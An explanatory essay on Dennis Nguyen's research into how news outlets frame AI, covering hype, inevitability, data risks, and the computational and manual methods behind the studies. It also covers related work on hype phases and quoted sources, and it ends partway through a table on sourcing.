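# Dennis Nguyen on hype, inevitability and risk in news coverage of AI

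## Nguyen's argument about AI in the news

Dennis Nguyen is a media scholar who studies how newspapers and technology magazines present artificial intelligence (AI). Utrecht University lists Nguyen as assistant professor of digital literacy and digital methods. It says Nguyen's current research covers how the public learns about AI and about datafication, which means turning more and more of daily life into data. The main news studies are Nguyen and Hekman's *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (2022), Nguyen's *How news media frame data risks in their coverage of big data and AI* (2023) and Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen's *Disappointment or hype?* (2026).

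Nguyen's published argument is more guarded than a common summary of it, which is that the press amplifies the promise of AI, makes its spread look inevitable and underplays its social risks. Much of the argument concerns what journalists should do.

### Framing, agenda-setting and technological determinism

News framing means selecting some aspects of a subject and making them more prominent in a news story. Suppose a hospital buys a program that reads X-rays. One newspaper prints the headline "Hospital's new AI reads scans in seconds" and another prints "Who answers when the hospital's AI gets it wrong?" Both headlines can be accurate, but the first draws readers' attention to speed and the second to liability.

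Researchers study different kinds of frames. An emphasis frame is the context in which a story places AI, such as business, research or regulation. Both hospital stories have a healthcare frame, but they differ in benefit or cost framing, which is whether an article mainly presents AI's advantages or its problems. Researchers therefore can't tell whether coverage is favorable to AI just by counting contexts.

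Agenda-setting concerns how much attention a subject gets. According to the theory, the more prominently editors cover an issue, the more important it becomes in public discussion. If a town council adopts software to rank benefit claims, one local paper might lead with "Council to rank benefit claims by algorithm", while its rival leads with "Market square to close for repaving" and leaves the software out. The rival has not slanted the story, but readers who rely on it won't know about the software and so can't form a view of it.

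Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt. The headline "AI is coming for office jobs. Are you ready?" is determinist because nobody in it decides anything and the reader can only prepare. "Insurer replaces 400 clerks with AI" presents the same kind of event as a company's decision, which a union or a regulator could contest.

### An abstract technology and a partial press

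Some technologies, such as cloning or fracking, are fairly easy to picture. Nguyen gives big data and AI as examples of technologies that are harder to grasp. AI is an umbrella term for algorithms that use large amounts of data to automate processes, and people encounter such systems all day through interfaces that hide how they work behind a carefully designed "user experience". Most people therefore have plenty of contact with AI but little information to draw on when they try to explain it.

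Nguyen and Beijnon (2023), in *The data subject and the myth of the 'black box'*, argue that technology companies use the metaphor of the black box, a machine nobody can see into, to legitimise abuses of power in how they handle data.

The news supplies part of the missing picture, but Nguyen is careful not to overstate its role. The 2023 paper also counts education and personal experience. *Your friendly AI assistant* (van Es and Nguyen, 2024), a study of how the chatbot ChatGPT represents itself, gives popular culture at least as much weight as the news in forming people's ideas of automated technology. Nguyen still studies journalism because it remains one of the few places where separate groups in a society encounter the same issues.

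In news coverage of AI, journalists give executives, researchers and politicians a platform for their views, and also judge those views and the people who hold them. Nguyen therefore rejects the idea that the press is impartial. He argues that every news organisation has an ideological background, a cultural setting and a business model that shape what its journalists write.

The bias could run towards industry or against it. Vicsek and colleagues describe one pressure in industry's favour, since reporters depend on companies and public bodies for leads, and public relations can sometimes shape the resulting stories. Nguyen also describes an opposing pressure, which the common summary leaves out. Online platforms have disrupted the news business, and publishers would on the whole gain from stronger regulation of technology companies, so they have a motive to play up data scandals.

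### AI as a superior expert and as a person

The most specific part of Nguyen and Hekman's argument is about wording. It builds on a study in which Bunz and Braghieri read four decades of British and American news about AI in medicine. They noticed that writers often presented AI as somehow superior to human experts, and that personifying it had become a convention.

Nguyen and Hekman object to the language of superiority because it places AI above people, which obscures that people made it and that it reflects their biases. They object to personification because it obscures who is responsible. For example, the invented headline "AI turns down women for engineering jobs" makes AI the subject and leaves out the employer who bought the screening tool, the vendor who trained it on the employer's past hiring, and the managers who let it run without checking the results. "Firm rejects women using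 tool trained on its past hires" is a clumsier headline, but it gives readers someone to question.

Nguyen and Hekman grant that AI improves on human performance in some cases. The point about responsibility holds even then, because a program that reads scans better than any radiologist still has a developer, a buyer and training data. Their complaint about claims of AI superiority depends more on how well the system performs. If a system outperforms people, a headline to that effect is accurate, and a critic can object only to what the article leaves out about how people built and tested it.

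Van Es and Nguyen argue that people describe AI in human terms partly out of habit, because the metaphors feel intuitive, and partly because doing so serves companies and researchers who need funding. They name companies as the main drivers of narratives that exaggerate AI's benefits and capabilities. They argue that critics of AI also use human terms. For example, saying that a chatbot "hallucinates" suggests that it perceives things as a person does.

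Van Es and Nguyen also argue that debates about superhuman AI feed hype and, even when the debates are about danger, distract from the present risks of unregulated automation. This is a claim about public attention, and they offer no measurements to support it. Worry about future systems might crowd out worry about current ones, or it might lead legislators to consider both. Van Es and Nguyen report a counter-argument from another scholar, Goode, that even sensational stories can draw a broader public into conversation about a complicated subject.

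Nguyen's later work is more cautious about personification. In *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026) distinguish several uses of language that credits chatbots with minds. A journalist may be repeating a company's hype, using a conventional shorthand, or attacking a chatbot, as when a writer calls it a "bullshitter". If that is right, the verbs alone don't show whether a journalist is approving or gullible.

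### Risks as man-made

"Data risks" is Nguyen's term for harms tied to data-driven technology. Nguyen counts them in four groups:

- Surveillance: the unsolicited collection of people's data, often out of their sight.
- Data bias: systems that work worse for some groups of people, or put them at a disadvantage.
- Cybersecurity: hacking, data theft and other attacks by criminals or states.
- Information disorder: false or misleading content and the manipulation of public debate.

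The four groups overlap. A police algorithm, for example, can both invade people's privacy and discriminate against them. Nguyen acknowledges that the list omits some risks, including unequal access to digital technology and cyberbullying. Job losses also fall outside the four groups, so an article about redundancies could be sharply critical of AI without mentioning any of the four. "Social risk" in the common summary is therefore broader than data risk.

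The 2023 paper calls data risks man-made in two senses. People create the harm by using technology unethically, whether or not they intend to. They also make the risk through language, by choosing the words, metaphors and contexts in which they discuss it. For example, when a town's police force connects its street cameras to face-recognition software, officials have decided to install the system and engineers have decided what data to train it on. Whether the town then argues about crime prevention, privacy or racial profiling depends on how journalists, officials and campaigners describe the cameras.

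Nguyen's paper treats risks as having tangible effects on people. Its point about language concerns which harms a society recognises and how serious it considers them. Those judgements vary with a person's position. For example, large-scale data collection is an opportunity for the organisation collecting the data but can threaten the freedom of the people it collects from.

The political conclusion rests mostly on the first sense. Nguyen closes by saying that data risks are "not inevitable but entirely man-made". If people's choices produce the harm, people can choose differently, and the public can fairly argue about how to govern the technology. This inference has a gap, because arms races are man-made too, and no single participant can easily call one off. Nguyen does not address that kind of problem in the 2023 paper, but does say that organisations should work out which risks their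 services carry and explain them to the people affected, and that regulators should consider how to hold organisations to these duties.

Nguyen concedes that "man-made" may sound like a truism to academics. He insists on it because lay readers often hear data and AI described as objective and non-political, and so may not share the assumption.

### Critical data literacy, without hype or hysteria

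What readers need, on this account, is critical data literacy: a lay person's ability to understand and judge how data and automated systems affect people and power. Nguyen divides it into four parts:

1. how data practices and algorithmic systems affect individuals directly, for example in their privacy, their security and their treatment by automated decisions;
2. how data and AI make some organisations richer and more powerful, and what follows for fairness and openness in society at large;
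3. how citizens can better protect themselves from harmful data practices;
4. how democratic governance should deal with the implications of big data and AI.

Nguyen's definition joins the personal and political sides, which earlier accounts had mainly treated separately. Its parts call for different kinds of journalism. An article on choosing a password manager helps with the third part but not the second, while a report on a privacy bill may help with the fourth without making readers immediately safer. Nguyen wants newsrooms to keep producing both kinds, because advice becomes outdated as companies change their services and policies.

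Journalists need the same literacy. Nguyen and Hekman expect AI to spread from a few specialist reporters into the work of colleagues who cover sport, finance or culture. These reporters need a sound conceptual grasp of what AI does and whom it affects, but not necessarily technical knowledge.

Nguyen asks journalists for concrete examples of data risks "without hype or hysteria", a standard that applies to exaggerated warnings as much as to excited coverage of product launches. Nguyen and Hekman warn that debates about new technology can polarise when people overhype the benefits or exaggerate the harms. As an example of exaggerated harms, Nguyen cites research from Israel that found a media panic over the mobile game Pokémon GO and its supposed effects on players' health and safety. In the German press, by contrast, coverage of privacy became more nuanced over the years. Nguyen's hopes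 for critical reporting are modest, because many people affected by data systems have no interest in it and some who read it will not change their minds.

### Where the common summary goes too far

Inevitability is the weakest part of the summary. The term "technological determinism" occurs once in the main text of Nguyen's 2023 paper, in a passing remark about the connotations of "big data" and "AI", and Nguyen and Hekman do not discuss it. Neither study was designed to count claims that AI is unstoppable. Nguyen's line about inevitability is about the risks of AI rather than its arrival. A newspaper could present the arrival of AI as certain and still treat all its harms as avoidable.

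The charge that the press amplifies AI's promise has more support. Vicsek and colleagues, including Nguyen, cite the 2022 study for the claim that English-language media largely framed AI in terms of expected benefits before ChatGPT. The study itself is milder and describes a balance that varies with context. Van Es and Nguyen use the strongest language about exaggeration, but direct it mainly at companies. As for whether the press underplays risk, the 2022 and 2023 counts found that coverage grew more critical over the decade. Nguyen's main complaint is that articles often name a risk without explaining it.

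The findings cover only what the articles contain. Nguyen takes from communication research the theories that heavy coverage makes an issue matter to the public and that frames influence attitudes. The claim that personifying AI shields its makers is also theory, since neither the 2022 nor the 2023 study tested whether readers blame developers less when a story personifies AI. Nguyen and Hekman call their results "mostly descriptive" and ask for research on audiences.

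The call for reporting that builds critical data literacy is a normative claim. Nguyen argues that if critical journalism can raise awareness of injustice elsewhere in society, injustice involving data and automation should be no exception. An editor could accept all the counts in these studies and still think that schools, not journalists, should teach people about algorithms. Nguyen replies that news may shape how people imagine a technology even if nobody assigns journalism that task.

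## What computer counts of articles show

Nguyen and Hekman published their study online in June 2022 and in print in 2024, so researchers cite it under either year. It covers 3,098 articles about AI that the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo ran between January 2010 and May 2021. The researchers used software to sort the articles by subject, search them for words linked to risk and score their tone. In 2023 Nguyen ran a similar analysis on 5,423 articles from the same four outlets.

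### How the 2022 study sorted and scored articles

Nguyen and Hekman searched for "AI", "A.I." and "artificial intelligence" and kept articles that used these terms at least twice in the body, or once in the title or short description. They reduced each article to its nouns, verbs and adjectives in their dictionary forms, so "robots" and "robot" counted as the same word. They dropped words found in fewer than five articles, which are too rare to connect articles, and words found in more than 40% of articles, which are too common to tell them apart.

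Next, the software gave each remaining word a weight in each article. It used TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which favours words that are frequent in one article and rare in the others. In its usual form the formula is:

weight = n × ln(N ÷ d)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs in the article, N is the total number of articles and d is the number of articles that contain the word. To use invented counts, suppose an article uses "radiologist" and "company" five times each. If 31 of the 3,098 articles contain "radiologist", its weight is 5 × ln(3,098 ÷ 31), or about 23. If 1,200 articles contain "company", its weight is 5 × ln(3,098 ÷ 1,200), or about 4.7. "Radiologist" is a much better clue to the article's subject because far fewer articles contain it.

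Each article is now a long list of weights, and the software can treat the list as a point in space. Articles with similar vocabulary lie close together. A procedure called k-means clustering then divides the points into k groups. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns every article to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its articles, and repeats until the groups settle. The aim is to make this total as small as possible:

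Σᵢ Σ(x in Sᵢ) ‖x − μᵢ‖²

Sᵢ is one group of articles, x is an article in that group and μᵢ is the group's centre. The formula adds up the squared distance between each article and the centre of its group.

The researchers have to choose k, the number of groups, themselves. Nguyen and Hekman used the "elbow method", trying several values and stopping where an extra group no longer explained much more of the variation between articles. They settled on 14 groups and named each one after looking at its ten most prominent words. The group whose words included "health", "medical", "care", "cancer" and "patient" became the healthcare frame, and the one whose words included "facial", "recognition", "government", "privacy" and "law" became the governance frame. Each article belongs to exactly one group, so a story about a lawsuit over a hospital's software has to count as either healthcare or governance.

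The researchers looked for the four data risks using the dictionary method, which counts a theme as present whenever an article contains a word from a prepared list. They built the list after reading 180 articles. For example, they treated "privacy" as a sign of surveillance, and "racism", "sexism" and "discrimination" as signs of data bias.

Tone scores came from Latent Semantic Scaling, a method in which the user supplies a few seed words, such as "good" and "bad". As the method's developer explains in *LSS*, the software uses these to estimate how positive or negative the other words in the collection are, then places each article on a single scale.

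Two researchers also coded 210 randomly chosen articles by hand. They agreed with the software's choice of frame in 90% of cases. Agreement among the two coders and the software was 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Nguyen and Hekman's own check suggests that their labels fit most articles, which is a good result for a method with known weaknesses. They follow an approach that Burscher, Vliegenthart and de Vreese (2016) developed in *Frames Beyond Words*, using 4,286 articles on nuclear power. When Burscher and colleagues clustered whole articles, the groups often formed around places and events. Articles on Chernobyl and Fukushima ended up in separate groups, although both were nuclear accidents. Agreement with human coders was only 0.52, but it rose to 0.71 when they used only headlines and opening paragraphs and removed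 names. Nguyen and Hekman do not describe limiting their analysis to headlines and openings.

However, the labels describe what stories are about. Burscher and colleagues concede that their clusters mostly don't capture whether a story is favourable or what it presents as the cause of a problem.

### What the 2022 study found

The number of AI articles nearly quadrupled between 2010 and 2015 and peaked in 2018. Before 2013 journalists mostly wrote about AI as a research subject or a theme in culture, but the range of subjects then widened quickly. Governance stories rose from 2 in 2012 to 84 in 2019. Stories about rivalry between the United States and China became visible around 2016. *A 'New Arms Race'?* (2022), a companion study by the same researchers, examines coverage of that rivalry in an American and a Hong Kong newspaper.

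The largest frame was "Robots in Culture", a mixed group that includes articles on science fiction and art, with 691 articles. Research followed with 564. Together they make up about two-fifths of the sample, while governance accounts for less than a tenth.

Nguyen and Hekman report that 54.9% of articles mention at least one of the four data risks. They also give the number of such articles as 1,761, but 54.9% of 3,098 is about 1,701. By either figure, slightly more than half the articles mention a risk.

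Risk words were much more common in some frames than in others. The table shows the share of articles that mention a given risk in seven of the 14 frames.

| Frame | Articles | Data bias | Surveillance | Cybersecurity | Information disorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 294 | 69.4% | 59.5% | 15.3% | 13.9% |
| Weapons | 110 | 55.5% | 38.2% | 27.3% | 9.1% |
| China and international competition | 112 | 39.3% | 55.4% | 55.4% | 8.0% |
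| Automation of labour | 93 | 39.8% | 15.1% | 11.8% | 1.1% |
| Research | 564 | 30.7% | 16.1% | 18.8% | 7.3% |
| Healthcare | 101 | 29.7% | 40.6% | 13.9% | 2.0% |
| Technology development | 179 | 11.2% | 12.3% | 17.9% | 5.0% |
| All 14 frames | 3,098 | 30.1% | 24.4% | 20.0% | 9.0% |

Data bias appears in 69.4% of governance stories but only 11.2% of technology-development stories. Nguyen and Hekman suggest that the harms of a new technology may be hard to foresee, or seem remote, until someone turns it into a product. This gap is the study's best evidence for a version of the common complaint about the press, because a reader who followed AI mainly through stories about new chips and neural networks would seldom have come across the word "discrimination".

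Some of the other contrasts result partly from the method. "Privacy" is one of the ten words that define the governance group, and it is also on the list of surveillance words. Articles that use it are more likely to be placed in the governance group and are certain to count as mentioning surveillance. The public discourse group has the same problem. Its defining words include "fake" and "news", and 57.5% of its articles mention information disorder, for which "fake news" is a search term. The data-bias contrast is more reliable because none of the published search terms for bias is among the ten words that define the governance group.

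Tone became more critical over the period. The two newspapers, the New York Times (average score −0.15) and the Guardian (−0.02), were also more negative than the two technology outlets, Wired (0.08) and Gizmodo (0.32). These differences are real but small. Scores varied widely within each outlet, with standard deviations between 0.81 and 1.2, and the published test result implies that outlet explains only about 3.5% of the variation in tone. Nguyen and Hekman suggest that politics may explain the gap, since both newspapers lean left, and they warn that centre-right papers might cover AI differently.

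The change in tone over time is harder to interpret. Editors ran more stories about regulation and weapons, which could have lowered the average tone even if reporters wrote about each subject as before. Nguyen and Hekman do not report tone separately for each frame, so readers can't tell whether journalists became more critical of AI or AI became involved in more contentious matters.

A few people wrote much of this coverage. The sample has 1,098 authors, most of them men, but Cade Metz alone wrote close to 200 articles for Wired and the New York Times, about 6% of the total. Tom Simonite at Wired and George Dvorsky at Gizmodo were also unusually prolific. One reporter's interests or change of employer can therefore noticeably affect an outlet's figures. The Guardian spread the work more evenly, and few of its writers also wrote for the American outlets.

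### The larger count in 2023

For the 2023 study, Nguyen added "big data" to the search terms. The search returned 17,813 articles, many of which mentioned the subject only in passing. Nguyen kept those with a search term in the headline or at least three times in the text, which left 5,423. In a hand check of 250 of them, about 85% were mainly about AI or big data.

Nguyen sorted these articles with topic modelling instead of k-means. The version he used, latent Dirichlet allocation, assumes that every article is a mixture of topics and that each topic makes some words more likely than others. The software infers the topics from the words that tend to occur together. It might classify an article about airport cameras as mostly security and partly privacy, whereas k-means would have to put it in one group. However, the results table counts each article under a single topic.

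To choose the number of topics, Nguyen tried every number from 2 to 20 and calculated a coherence score for each, which estimates how easily people could interpret the topics. Twelve topics scored highest, at 0.47. Two researchers named the topics separately and then agreed on final labels. Political topics made up 36.3% of the articles, research 25.3%, platforms and products 16.3%, and AI and data in wider society the remaining 22%.

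The dictionary method found a data risk in 47% of AI articles and 46% of big-data articles. Data bias appeared in 20% of AI articles and 16% of big-data articles, while surveillance appeared in about 30% of big-data articles and 20% of AI articles. Nguyen links the difference to how people used the technologies, because big data raised questions about data collection, while AI systems increasingly made decisions about individuals.

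References to risk increased during the 2010s but began to fall in 2020. Nguyen does not explain the fall, which counts against the view that coverage becomes more critical every year. It is also unclear whether the earlier rise was a lasting change or a response to a few scandals and an American election.

The 2023 study and the earlier one both report frequent and growing references to risk, but their mixes of outlets are very different, which makes it harder to treat the later study as confirmation of the earlier one.

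| Outlet | Articles in the 2022 study | Articles in the 2023 study |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 454 (15%) | 3,095 (57%) |
| Guardian | 1,249 (40%) | 271 (5%) |
| Wired | 694 (22%) | 1,850 (34%) |
| Gizmodo | 701 (23%) | 207 (4%) |

The New York Times supplies about 15% of the 2022 sample and 57% of the 2023 sample, so the later figures largely describe one newspaper. The Guardian's share fell from about 40% to about 5%. Stricter selection can't explain the large rise in New York Times articles, and adding big data accounts for only 866 of the 3,095. Coverage peaked in 2018 in the earlier study and in 2021 in the later one. The studies share an author, four outlets, most of a decade and the same four risks. The 2023 study is therefore not a replication, and the drop from 54.9% to 47% doesn't show whether journalists mentioned risks less often.

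### What a keyword hit means

A hit shows that an article contains a word. An investigation into a welfare algorithm that discriminates against migrants counts once for data bias, and so does a product review whose last line mentions critics' concerns about discrimination. Nguyen and Hekman acknowledge that some articles in their sample discuss AI in depth while others barely mention it. For this reason, the 2023 study adds a close reading of 400 articles.

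Nguyen found that in about 15% of cases the risk word was not directly related to AI or big data. For example, a profile of a robotics executive might mention an old sex-discrimination lawsuit. If the error rate were the same throughout, and no affected article also contained a valid risk word, the 47% figure for AI articles would fall to about 40%. The dictionary also misses risks that journalists describe in other words, because Nguyen could list only terms he knew from the literature and his own reading. Nobody has measured how far the two errors cancel out.

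A steady error rate would have little effect on the trend, but the rate may have changed for two reasons. The average article in the 2022 study grew from 1,003 words in 2010 to 1,394 in 2020. A longer article has more chances to include a listed word, and Nguyen and Hekman report no adjustment for length. Vocabulary also changed. Nguyen notes that the phrase "fake news" spread around the world with the 2016 American election. A journalist writing about invented online stories in 2011 would probably have used a different phrase, so the software could have missed the article. The rise in risk references is probably real, given the growth of governance stories and the more critical tone, but its size is uncertain.

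Research on methods supports a limited use of such counts. In *Text as data*, Grimmer and Stewart (2013) call automated methods "no substitute for careful thought and close reading" and ask researchers to validate them for each problem. In *Capturing a News Frame*, Eisele, Heidenreich and colleagues (2023) compared several automated methods with hand coding of Austrian newspapers' coverage of the European Union. They argue that topic models can't separate the issue an article covers from how the article frames it. Supervised machine learning, in which software learns from articles that people have coded, did better. Nguyen recommends supervised learning for future work on data risks.

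In *Computational frame analysis revisited*, Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a simple program, which ignores word order, and tested it on American coverage of the 2022 mpox outbreak. On whether an article was really about mpox, its agreement with human coders was 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance. On which frames the article contained, agreement was only 0.28. The human coders' agreement with each other started at 0.57 and reached 0.84 after they discussed their disagreements. Nguyen's counts mostly involve the first, easier kind of task, which helps to explain their high agreement scores. They are good evidence of where AI appears in the news, but weaker evidence of how journalists present it.

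Neither study has a matching dictionary for benefits. In the sentiment analysis, words about efficiency, progress and support were prominent among the positive terms, but Nguyen and Hekman do not count how many articles promise a benefit. Without that count, a finding that half the articles mention a risk can't show that the press amplified AI's promise or that its coverage was balanced.

### Harms outside the four groups

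The dictionary has no category for job loss, concentrated power or loss of control over AI. In the 2022 study, clustering placed 93 articles in the automation-of-labour frame, but the risk count doesn't show how many of them warned about unemployment and how many welcomed higher productivity.

Journalists did write about some of these harms. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes a study by Fast and Horvitz of 30 years of New York Times coverage, which found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hopes for uses such as healthcare. Nguyen's samples included the Times, but his dictionary was not designed to count this concern.

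A broader list can change which risks appear to get the most attention. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used a language model to identify negative effects of AI in articles from January 2022 to October 2024 and sort them into seven categories. In American outlets, the largest category was socioeconomic and environmental harm, which appeared in 37.3% of the articles that reported a negative effect. This shows how much a four-part list could leave out. The figure can't fill the gap in the earlier counts, though, because the category combines economic effects with inequality and environmental damage, and the articles are later than Nguyen's.

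The counts therefore can't show whether the press underplayed these harms between 2010 and 2021. The most surprising omission is concentrated power, because Nguyen's own definition of critical data literacy includes understanding how organisations use data and AI to gain wealth and power.

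## What reading articles one by one shows

A reader can judge things a keyword search can't, such as whether the journalist explains a risk or lets a company describe its own product unchallenged. For the 2023 study, Nguyen read 400 articles that mention a data risk. Vicsek and colleagues had people code 208 newspaper articles for benefits, costs and hype.

### Risks that journalists name but don't explain

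Nguyen drew 100 articles at random for each of the four data risks. He looked at their themes, their metaphors and how deeply they discussed the risk.

Journalists explained surveillance most fully when they covered a particular scandal. Wired's "Everything You Need to Know About Facebook and Cambridge Analytica" (2018) tries to tell lay readers what data tracking means for them. Many other articles mention privacy only in passing. Even stories about privacy scandals often leave it unclear what happens to ordinary users whose data a company has taken, and the most concrete harms they mention are usually targeted advertising and manipulation on social media. Journalists were more specific about government surveillance. Nguyen thinks the coverage of privacy is vague partly because the consequences of data collection are hard to foresee and often invisible to the person affected. For example,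 a woman whose insurer raises her premium may never learn that records from her fitness app contributed to the increase.

Journalists were clearer about who suffers from data bias and why. One of Nguyen's examples is the New York Times story "As Cameras Track Detroit's Residents, a Debate Ensues Over Racial Bias" (2019), about police technology. Other articles covered face recognition that fails on black faces, hiring software that repeats past prejudice, and programs that put people in the wrong category. Journalists traced these problems to developers who didn't know how their systems affected different groups, to government policies, or to older patterns of discrimination. Some also reported that software might reduce human prejudice in hiring. But Nguyen thinks journalists still present bias as mainly a concern for certain groups, when it should concern everyone.

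Cybersecurity stories usually have a culprit. Those about attacks by states tend to involve China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A typical example is "U.S. Fears Data Stolen by Chinese Hacker Could Identify Spies" (New York Times, 2015). Some other cybersecurity stories give readers practical advice, for instance on passwords.

Nguyen worries that coverage of information disorder may exaggerate the threat. Several articles, such as "The Week in Tech: Democracy Under Siege" (New York Times, 2018), treat false content online as a threat to the survival of democracy. Journalists often gave little information about how much "fake news" affects the way people vote. News organisations depend on social media platforms but have a tense relationship with them, which Nguyen suggests may encourage sensational reporting on this subject.

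Nguyen's main criticism is that many journalists name a risk without saying how it harms people or what causes it. He doesn't count the articles that do this, so a reader can't tell whether it's a third of them or most. He chose all 400 articles because they mention a risk, so they can't show how often journalists left out a risk they should have mentioned. An editor might also dispute his standard, since a reporter with 600 words to cover a court ruling on face recognition may reasonably assume readers know why the technology is controversial.

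Still, the close reading complicates the claim that the press underplays risk. Nguyen describes journalists as often vague about privacy, fairly specific about bias and sometimes alarmist about disinformation. He found the reporting nuanced overall, often covering both the benefits and the downsides of an innovation. He also found some hype and hysteria, citing Wired's "The AI Cold War That Threatens Us All" (2018) as an example.

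### A two-part test for hype

Vicsek and colleagues work in the sociology of expectations, which studies how predictions about a technology affect the present. If investors believe a technology will transform medicine, they fund it, whether or not the prediction later comes true. Researchers in this field therefore care about how widely and strongly people express an expectation, as well as its accuracy.

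The researchers say that a technology is in a hype phase only if its coverage meets two conditions:

- Journalists use hype rhetoric, meaning language that raises very high positive expectations, such as superlatives or talk of revolution.
- The amount of coverage is rising.

Suppose a newspaper runs five articles a year on fusion power, all promising a revolution. Its coverage contains hype rhetoric, but there is no hype phase. If the paper increases that to 50 articles and the new ones are mostly about planning permission, coverage has risen but there is still no hype. A rise from a low base can count as hype, so the researchers add the term "massive-scale hype" for cases where the subject also takes up a large part of the news.

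They applied the test to articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022, the last full year before ChatGPT. Each article was listed in a news database as mainly about AI and discussed it in the title or first paragraph. Three graduate students coded the articles on 40 variables. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was generally above 0.80, which is high for judgements of this kind.

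Most articles contained no hype rhetoric. Most also lacked its opposite, disappointment rhetoric (claims that AI has fallen short of earlier expectations), though this was more common than hype. When hype did appear, it usually took up one or two sentences and came from people in industry who were developing the product. An article about Amazon's voice assistant, for example, included the claim that we live in "the golden era of AI". Disappointment could run through a whole article. The New York Times published a long account of how IBM's Watson system had failed to live up to its promise, and the Wall Street Journal ran the headline "Tech giants pour billions into AI, but hype doesn't always match reality".

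The volume of coverage is harder to interpret. The three newspapers published little about AI until 2015. Coverage then rose to a peak in 2019, fell, and surged in 2023. The year under study came between the peak and the surge, when coverage was low compared with 2019 but high compared with 2012. Vicsek and colleagues acknowledge that whether coverage seems high or low depends on the comparison. It also depends on how researchers select articles, since Nguyen's two automated counts peaked in different years.

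They conclude that AI was not in a hype phase in these newspapers. They call the mood "disillusionment", a term from fuel cell research for a period when expectations are no longer extravagant but still more positive than negative. The scarcity of hype rhetoric is better evidence for this than the trend in the volume of coverage.

The up-and-down pattern also counts against the Gartner Hype Cycle, because coverage of AI has had at least two peaks. In that well-known model from a consulting firm, a technology has one large peak of excitement, then a trough, then steady use.

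Attention to AI had dipped in early 2022, when one would expect the least hype, so the sober coverage from that period doesn't show how the same papers wrote about AI in 2019. The researchers warn that the New York Times and the Washington Post may be more critical than other outlets. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* offers some support for the result. It describes a study of the New York Times and two foreign newspapers from 2020 to 2023 that also found more critical coverage than people had assumed.

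The definition leaves out what some scholars call "doomsday hype", which combines very high expectations of AI's abilities with predictions of catastrophe. The omission made little difference in 2021–22, when few articles discussed AI as a threat to humanity's existence, but it would matter much more in a study of later coverage.

### Benefits, costs and one newspaper's weight

The coders also recorded whether each article gave more prominence to AI's benefits or its drawbacks. Benefits were more prominent in 46% of articles and drawbacks in 37%. Only 18% mentioned benefits without any drawbacks, and 15% mentioned drawbacks without any benefits. The automated counts had no comparable figure for benefits.

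The papers differed a great deal:

| Newspaper | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | 100 | 58% | 27% | 15% |
| New York Times | 60 | 38% | 43% | 18% |
| Washington Post | 48 | 29% | 50% | 21% |
| All articles together | 208 | 46% | 37% | 17% |

The Wall Street Journal supplies almost half the articles, so it has almost half the influence on the bottom row. If each newspaper counts equally instead, the averages are:

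mainly benefits: (58.0 + 38.3 + 29.2) ÷ 3 ≈ 42%

mainly costs: (27.0 + 43.3 + 50.0) ÷ 3 ≈ 40%

The lead for benefits shrinks from about nine percentage points to about two, so much of it comes from one business newspaper that wrote about AI more often than the others. The original figures correctly describe all the AI articles these papers published, but they are a poor guide to the typical paper because two of the three leaned towards costs.

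Benefit framing is also different from hype, since a reporter can describe a warehouse robot that saves money without suggesting that it will change civilisation. The Wall Street Journal was the most favourable paper but used hype rhetoric no more than the others, and some of its articles were mainly attacks on AI hype. The Washington Post was the most critical paper but had the most articles with hype rhetoric.

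In the year studied, the three newspapers mostly wrote about AI as an everyday technology, and they often lowered expectations. These results don't fit a simple claim that the press amplifies hype, but they can't settle whether the newspapers amplified anything. Amplification means making a message stronger or spreading it further. To test for it, a researcher would have to compare what companies said about their products with what newspapers then printed, and Vicsek and colleagues studied only the newspapers.

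The paper makes earlier coverage sound more favourable than Nguyen and Hekman themselves did, so a reader of both studies could mistake a difference in wording for a change in the news. The paper's description may still be true, because most other studies of those years found largely positive coverage.

#### What counted as a cost

The most common cost was that AI didn't work well enough. The coders found shortcomings of this kind in 53% of articles.

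| Cost | Share of articles | Benefit | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical shortcomings | 53% | Works fast or well | 57% |
| Power, regulation and oversight | 27% | Economic gains | 29% |
| Bias and inequality | 25% | Better lives and well-being | 25% |
| Surveillance and privacy | 20% | Medical benefits | 16% |
| Ethical concerns | 19% | Environmental benefits | 8% |
| Crime, war and security | 10% | Less bias or inequality | 7% |
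| Fake news and deepfakes | 9% | | |

An article about a chatbot that gives clumsy answers counts as cost framing even if the chatbot harms nobody. The 37% figure therefore doesn't measure how much attention the papers gave to social harm, which matters for the charge that the press underplays social risk. The New York Times wrote most often about technical shortcomings, while the Washington Post paid more attention than the Times to power, regulation and ethics, so the two papers were critical in different ways.

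The category "power, regulation and oversight" appeared in more than a quarter of articles. This is some evidence that journalists wrote about concentrated power, although this category also covers ordinary disputes over rules. Nguyen's earlier dictionary had no category for concentrated power.

The case that news coverage underplayed risk is strongest for job losses. Only five of the 208 articles mentioned fear of massive job losses, although such forecasts had been prominent in the 2010s. Vicsek and colleagues call this surprising. It fits the mood of disappointment, because a journalist who thinks AI is clumsy has little reason to expect it to replace many workers. Some articles even welcomed the slow progress because it preserved jobs. A count of articles can't show whether five was too few, because that depends on how likely such losses were.

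The coding gives little information about inevitability. Coders ignored whether a journalist presented a benefit or cost as possible or certain, unless the article described it as unlikely. "AI could help doctors find tumours" and "AI will transform every hospital" could therefore both count as benefits, but a study of inevitability would have to separate them.

### Who gets quoted

Vicsek and colleagues' most original result concerns invested sources, the quoted people who work on or profit from the AI product under discussion. These include university researchers as well as company staff. A professor who has spent five years building a diagnostic program may not sell anything, but still has a reputation, a grant and pride at stake.

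| Whom the article quotes | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only invested sources | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested and other sources | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| No invested sources | 41 | 12% | 71% |

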